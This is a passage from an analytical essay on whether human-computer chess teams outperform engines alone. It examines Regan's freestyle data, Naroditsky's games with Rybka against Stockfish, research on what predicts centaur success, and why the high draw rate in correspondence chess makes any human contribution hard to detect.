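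His first version, from 2010, used Rybka 3 as the grader. Many of the freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so they could have earned good grades just by playing like it. In 2013 he therefore redid the study with the newly released Stockfish 4. During the freestyle years, only its ancestor, Glaurung, had existed. The new version, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compares 850 freestyle performances, each of at least 100 moves, with 849 by lone programs from the same years. About half of the program-only performances come from computer championships and similar events, and the rest come from CEGT, which runs long matches between programs.

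Regan ranked all the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, and again by average error. If teams and programs had played equally well, each should have taken about half of the top places. In the ranking by agreement with Stockfish, the teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. In the ranking by average error, they took slightly fewer than half. Adjusting the error for how one-sided the position was made little difference.

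The teams could have agreed with Stockfish more often without choosing better moves, because a team that follows the majority of its programs will tend to play moves that other programs, including Stockfish, also choose. If a team agrees with Stockfish more often than a program does but has the same average error, its average error on the moves where it disagrees must be larger. This would happen if teams usually played the consensus move and occasionally tried a weaker human idea. Regan's figures only hint at this pattern, because they are counts of top performances rather than averages.

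The comparison of errors is somewhat unfair to the teams. The lone programs did well because of the CEGT matches, which allowed three minutes a move (two hours for the first 40 moves), while a 60-move freestyle game allowed each side between 1.25 and 2 minutes a move. With equal time, the teams might have done better than the programs. When Regan added games by programs from the following five years, the teams kept their lead in agreement and came closer to matching the programs on errors, even though the newer programs were stronger. But the hardware also varied, and the grades don't correct for it.

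Regan has a method for converting errors into an estimated rating, which might seem to offer a clearer answer. As Regan explains in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), he fits a model of a player's choices to their moves and uses it to predict the player's average error on a fixed set of positions. The error is in pawns, scaled down in one-sided positions. The rating is then:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

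A player who makes no errors by Rybka 3's standards gets a rating of 3571, and one with an average error of 0.0572 pawns per move gets about 2690. Near the top of the scale, a gap of 50 rating points corresponds to only 0.003 pawns per move, yet a team 50 points stronger than its program would be expected to score 57% against it.

The method can't reliably detect a gap that small. Regan warns in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the ratings probably lose resolution before 3100 and really measure similarity to Rybka 3. From 311 moves in the 2011 computer championship, he rates the program Junior at 3065, plus or minus 120 points. With 1,668 moves by four other programs in 2015, the margin of error is still 50 points. The freestyle games contain far more moves, which would reduce random error but not a bias towards Rybka 3. A rating estimate that puts freestyle teams a few dozen points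 above programs is therefore weak evidence of synergy.

Judging by Regan's data, freestyle teams in 2005 to 2008 probably played about as well as lone programs and possibly a little better, so "overwhelming" is much too strong a word for their advantage.

Even if teams clearly beat programs alone in Rybka 3's time, we could conclude little about teams today, because programs were then much closer to the best humans. Rybka 3 was rated about 3050, roughly 200 points above Kasparov's peak of 2851. Ignoring the problems of comparing human and computer ratings, a player at Kasparov's best would have scored about 24% against it, while Carlsen at his peak would score around 1% against a recent Stockfish. A human who can score 24% against a program must be right in a fair number of their disagreements.

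### A grandmaster with an old program

In July 2014 the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky played four games against Stockfish 5 with Rybka 3 as his assistant. The organisers wanted to know whether a strong human could make up the difference between an old program and a new one. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky puts the ratings at about 3050 for Rybka and 3290 for Stockfish. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Stockfish had no database of openings, which Naroditsky expected to give him a significant advantage.

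Naroditsky and Rybka lost the first three games to Stockfish and drew the last, scoring 0.5 points. By the Elo formula, Rybka's expected score without him was 0.20 per game, or 0.8 points in four. One more draw instead of a loss would have put the team above that, so the match can't show whether Naroditsky made Rybka stronger or weaker. Finding out would have required Rybka to play Stockfish without him under the same conditions, preferably for a few hundred games.

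Naroditsky's account of his decisions is more informative than the score. In the first game, after starting to panic, he "blindly followed" Rybka's top suggestion and lost a pawn for nothing. By move 28 he no longer trusted Rybka and rejected its advice to open a line on the queenside, though he later decided the advice was correct. In the second game, he rightly rejected a capture Rybka recommended and held a solid position for another 40 moves. Then, tired of defending, he quickly played a move that Rybka briefly preferred, and it ruined his position. He says he would never have made it if he had thought for himself. In the third game, Rybka recommended exchanging knights. Naroditsky refused because he didn't want to open a line towards his king, and Stockfish gained control of the game.

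So he followed Rybka at two of the worst moments to do so and overrode it at two others when it was right. His trust seems to have depended as much on his mood and Rybka's latest mistake as on the position. The previous section described this problem with selective overriding, and here it affected a grandmaster who presumably also knew a great deal about chess programs.

The draw shows the human contribution at its best, because Naroditsky used his knowledge that programs tend to misjudge closed positions. He played the opening he knew best, although Rybka rated it very poorly. Stockfish soon closed the centre, which pleased him, and later let him block the rest of the board too. It still evaluated its position as clearly better, but shuffled its pieces until the 50-move rule made the game a draw. Naroditsky thinks he could even have tried to win.

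A better process might also have helped. Naroditsky often moved almost instantly, and at one point in the second game he had about 30 minutes left while Stockfish had about ten. He could have let Rybka search for longer before he moved.

### What predicts success with a program

If Kasparov's lesson about process is right, being good at chess should matter less once everybody has a program, and some other skill should matter more. Krakowski and colleagues tested this with 112 people who had played in centaur or program-only tournaments, comparing their results in those formats with their ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. In program-only tournaments, people select the program, adjust its settings and prepare its openings, but the program plays the game by itself.

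| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Program-only chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each side's moves | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur chess, this advantage almost disappeared. The coefficient for rating's effect on winning rather than drawing fell from 0.0048 to 0.0001 per point, and the margin of error allows an effect at most about a fifth as large as in ordinary chess. This supports the first half of Kasparov's lesson well.

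Krakowski and colleagues conclude the same for program-only chess, but 122 games are too few to confirm it. The coefficient is −0.0208, with a margin of error more than ten times the effect in ordinary chess. We'd still expect a person's chess rating to matter little when they don't choose the moves.

Past results with programs did predict success. Players whose record in centaur chess was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Players with better records in program-only chess lost less often in that format, but this result was no longer statistically significant in the 74 games with known program ratings. The researchers found some background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of the 12 had studied computing or data science, and only six had an official chess rating. Those six ratings averaged 1,994, the level of a good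 club player.

The researchers interpret a good record as a new human skill at selecting, adjusting and guiding programs, but it could also reflect a good computer. They measured the strength of a player's machine by the program's rating, which doesn't account for whether it ran on one processor or 32. Someone who bought an expensive computer would keep winning and seem to have a lasting talent for centaur chess. As a less circular measure of skill, the researchers counted how many different programs a person had used before. People who had used more lost fewer centaur games, but these enthusiasts probably had better computers too.

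Even if the skill is real, it doesn't imply that human-program teams are stronger than programs alone, because the study compares centaur players only with each other. All the main findings would look the same if every human in a centaur tournament made their program weaker, some more than others. The players who interfered least would win repeatedly, their chess ratings would hardly matter, and a computer scientist with modest chess skills might well do best because they'd be less tempted to overrule the program.

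### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation doesn't forbid computers in its championships, although Regan remarks that even finalists don't see their use as clear-cut. Players have far more time to direct a program's search than they had in freestyle tournaments, so this is where we'd most expect them to improve on what the program would play alone.

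Nearly all games between leading correspondence players now end in draws. The usual explanation is that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough, which almost everyone believes, though it hasn't been proved. If so, a player can win only when the opponent makes a mistake, and players with a strong program and plenty of time make few.

The draws make a human contribution very hard to detect. Suppose one player directs the program well enough to win two out of every three games that aren't drawn. The table shows how many games we'd need for an 80% chance of detecting this advantage. The first two rows use the draw rates from Krakowski and colleagues' centaur and program-only tournaments, and the others use invented rates.

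| Share of draws | Score of a player who never loses | Games needed to detect the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 73% | 150 |
| 77% | 61.5% | 300 |
| 90% | 55% | 700 |
| 97% | 51.5% | 2,300 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 7,100 |

A correspondence game can last for more than a year, so a player won't finish 2,300 of them in a lifetime.

Draws also limit ratings. Regan points out that if a program can draw some share of its games against any opponent, no opponent can be rated more than a certain amount above it. If that share is 97%, the limit is about 10 points. A human could understand the positions much better than the program and still gain no more than that, because the extra understanding would almost never change a result.

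A run of draws could therefore mean that the humans contribute nothing, or that the humans on both sides contribute a lot. Correspondence games are also played between human-program teams, so even the rare wins don't show what a program would have scored alone. The federation could learn more by letting some programs enter without human help, and more still by starting games from positions that already favour one side, with each opponent playing both sides in turn. That would produce fewer draws and give a human who understood the positions better a better chance of winning.

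### Human direction or more computing power

Some players believe that humans can still usefully guide a program when there is enough time. They can choose an opening that leads to positions the program handles badly, tell it to spend a night analysing a move it ranked fifth, or recognise a blocked position that no amount of calculation will open. Ljubomir Ljubojević, once ranked third in the world, gave an example in an interview that a reader quotes in the comments under Naroditsky's article. He had tried moves he chose by intuition, which the program didn't rank among its best four or five. After 40 hours of calculation, he said, the program ranked his move first.

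People on the other side of the dispute could use the same example. If the program finds the move after 40 hours, a computer 100 times faster would find it in 24 minutes, and the grandmaster would have nothing to add. Ljubojević doesn't say how many of his intuitions the program still rejected after 40 hours.

More computing power can't replace every kind of direction, though. In Naroditsky's drawn game, Stockfish evaluated the blocked position wrongly, and searching a few moves further might not have corrected the error. Better software can also matter more than faster hardware. Regan cites an experiment in which a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program that had 50 times as much computing power. Picking the right program is therefore important, but the human does it before the game, and everybody can make the same choice when the best program is free.

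The two sides are partly answering different questions, so both could be right. A human might make a program slightly stronger on the same computer, which would be synergy, but nobody would need the human if a faster computer provided the same improvement for less money. With today's programs, a human probably adds close to nothing during an ordinary game, since the program is right in nearly all disagreements and most of its errors don't lose the game. For slow games, this is a judgement based on the gap in strength between humans and programs, because nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle it.

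The human may not be needed to choose between programs either. The February 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* says that the human's job in centaur chess was mostly to decide which program to trust when they disagreed. It quotes a Wired article about a system that takes over this job. Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten decision-making systems built from AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy. If one approach got stuck, the program switched to another. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to confuse chess programs.

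This is good evidence that a team of programs can outplay its original member, and it is consistent with Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated teams, in which a trained network also chose between players. But the post's title is an overstatement. A research system that switches between relatives of AlphaZero doesn't show that programs have replaced people in centaur tournaments. It also doesn't show that programs choose better than an experienced freestyle player would, because nobody tested the two on the same task.

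### How rarely researchers test for synergy

Studies typically lack such comparisons. Ciancarini and Pareschi surveyed 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026 and placed seven in a category that covers both synergy and complementarity. Probably fewer than seven test for synergy, because the category, as they acknowledge, doesn't distinguish a team that beats its program from a human who merely plays better with help. None of the 28 groups that involve language models is among the seven, although people increasingly use these models as chess tutors and commentators.

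Ciancarini and Pareschi recommend that future studies report scores for the human alone, the program alone and the team, along with how strong each partner is and who has the final say. Freestyle organisers could have collected most of this in 2005 by entering a second copy of each team's computer to play on its own.
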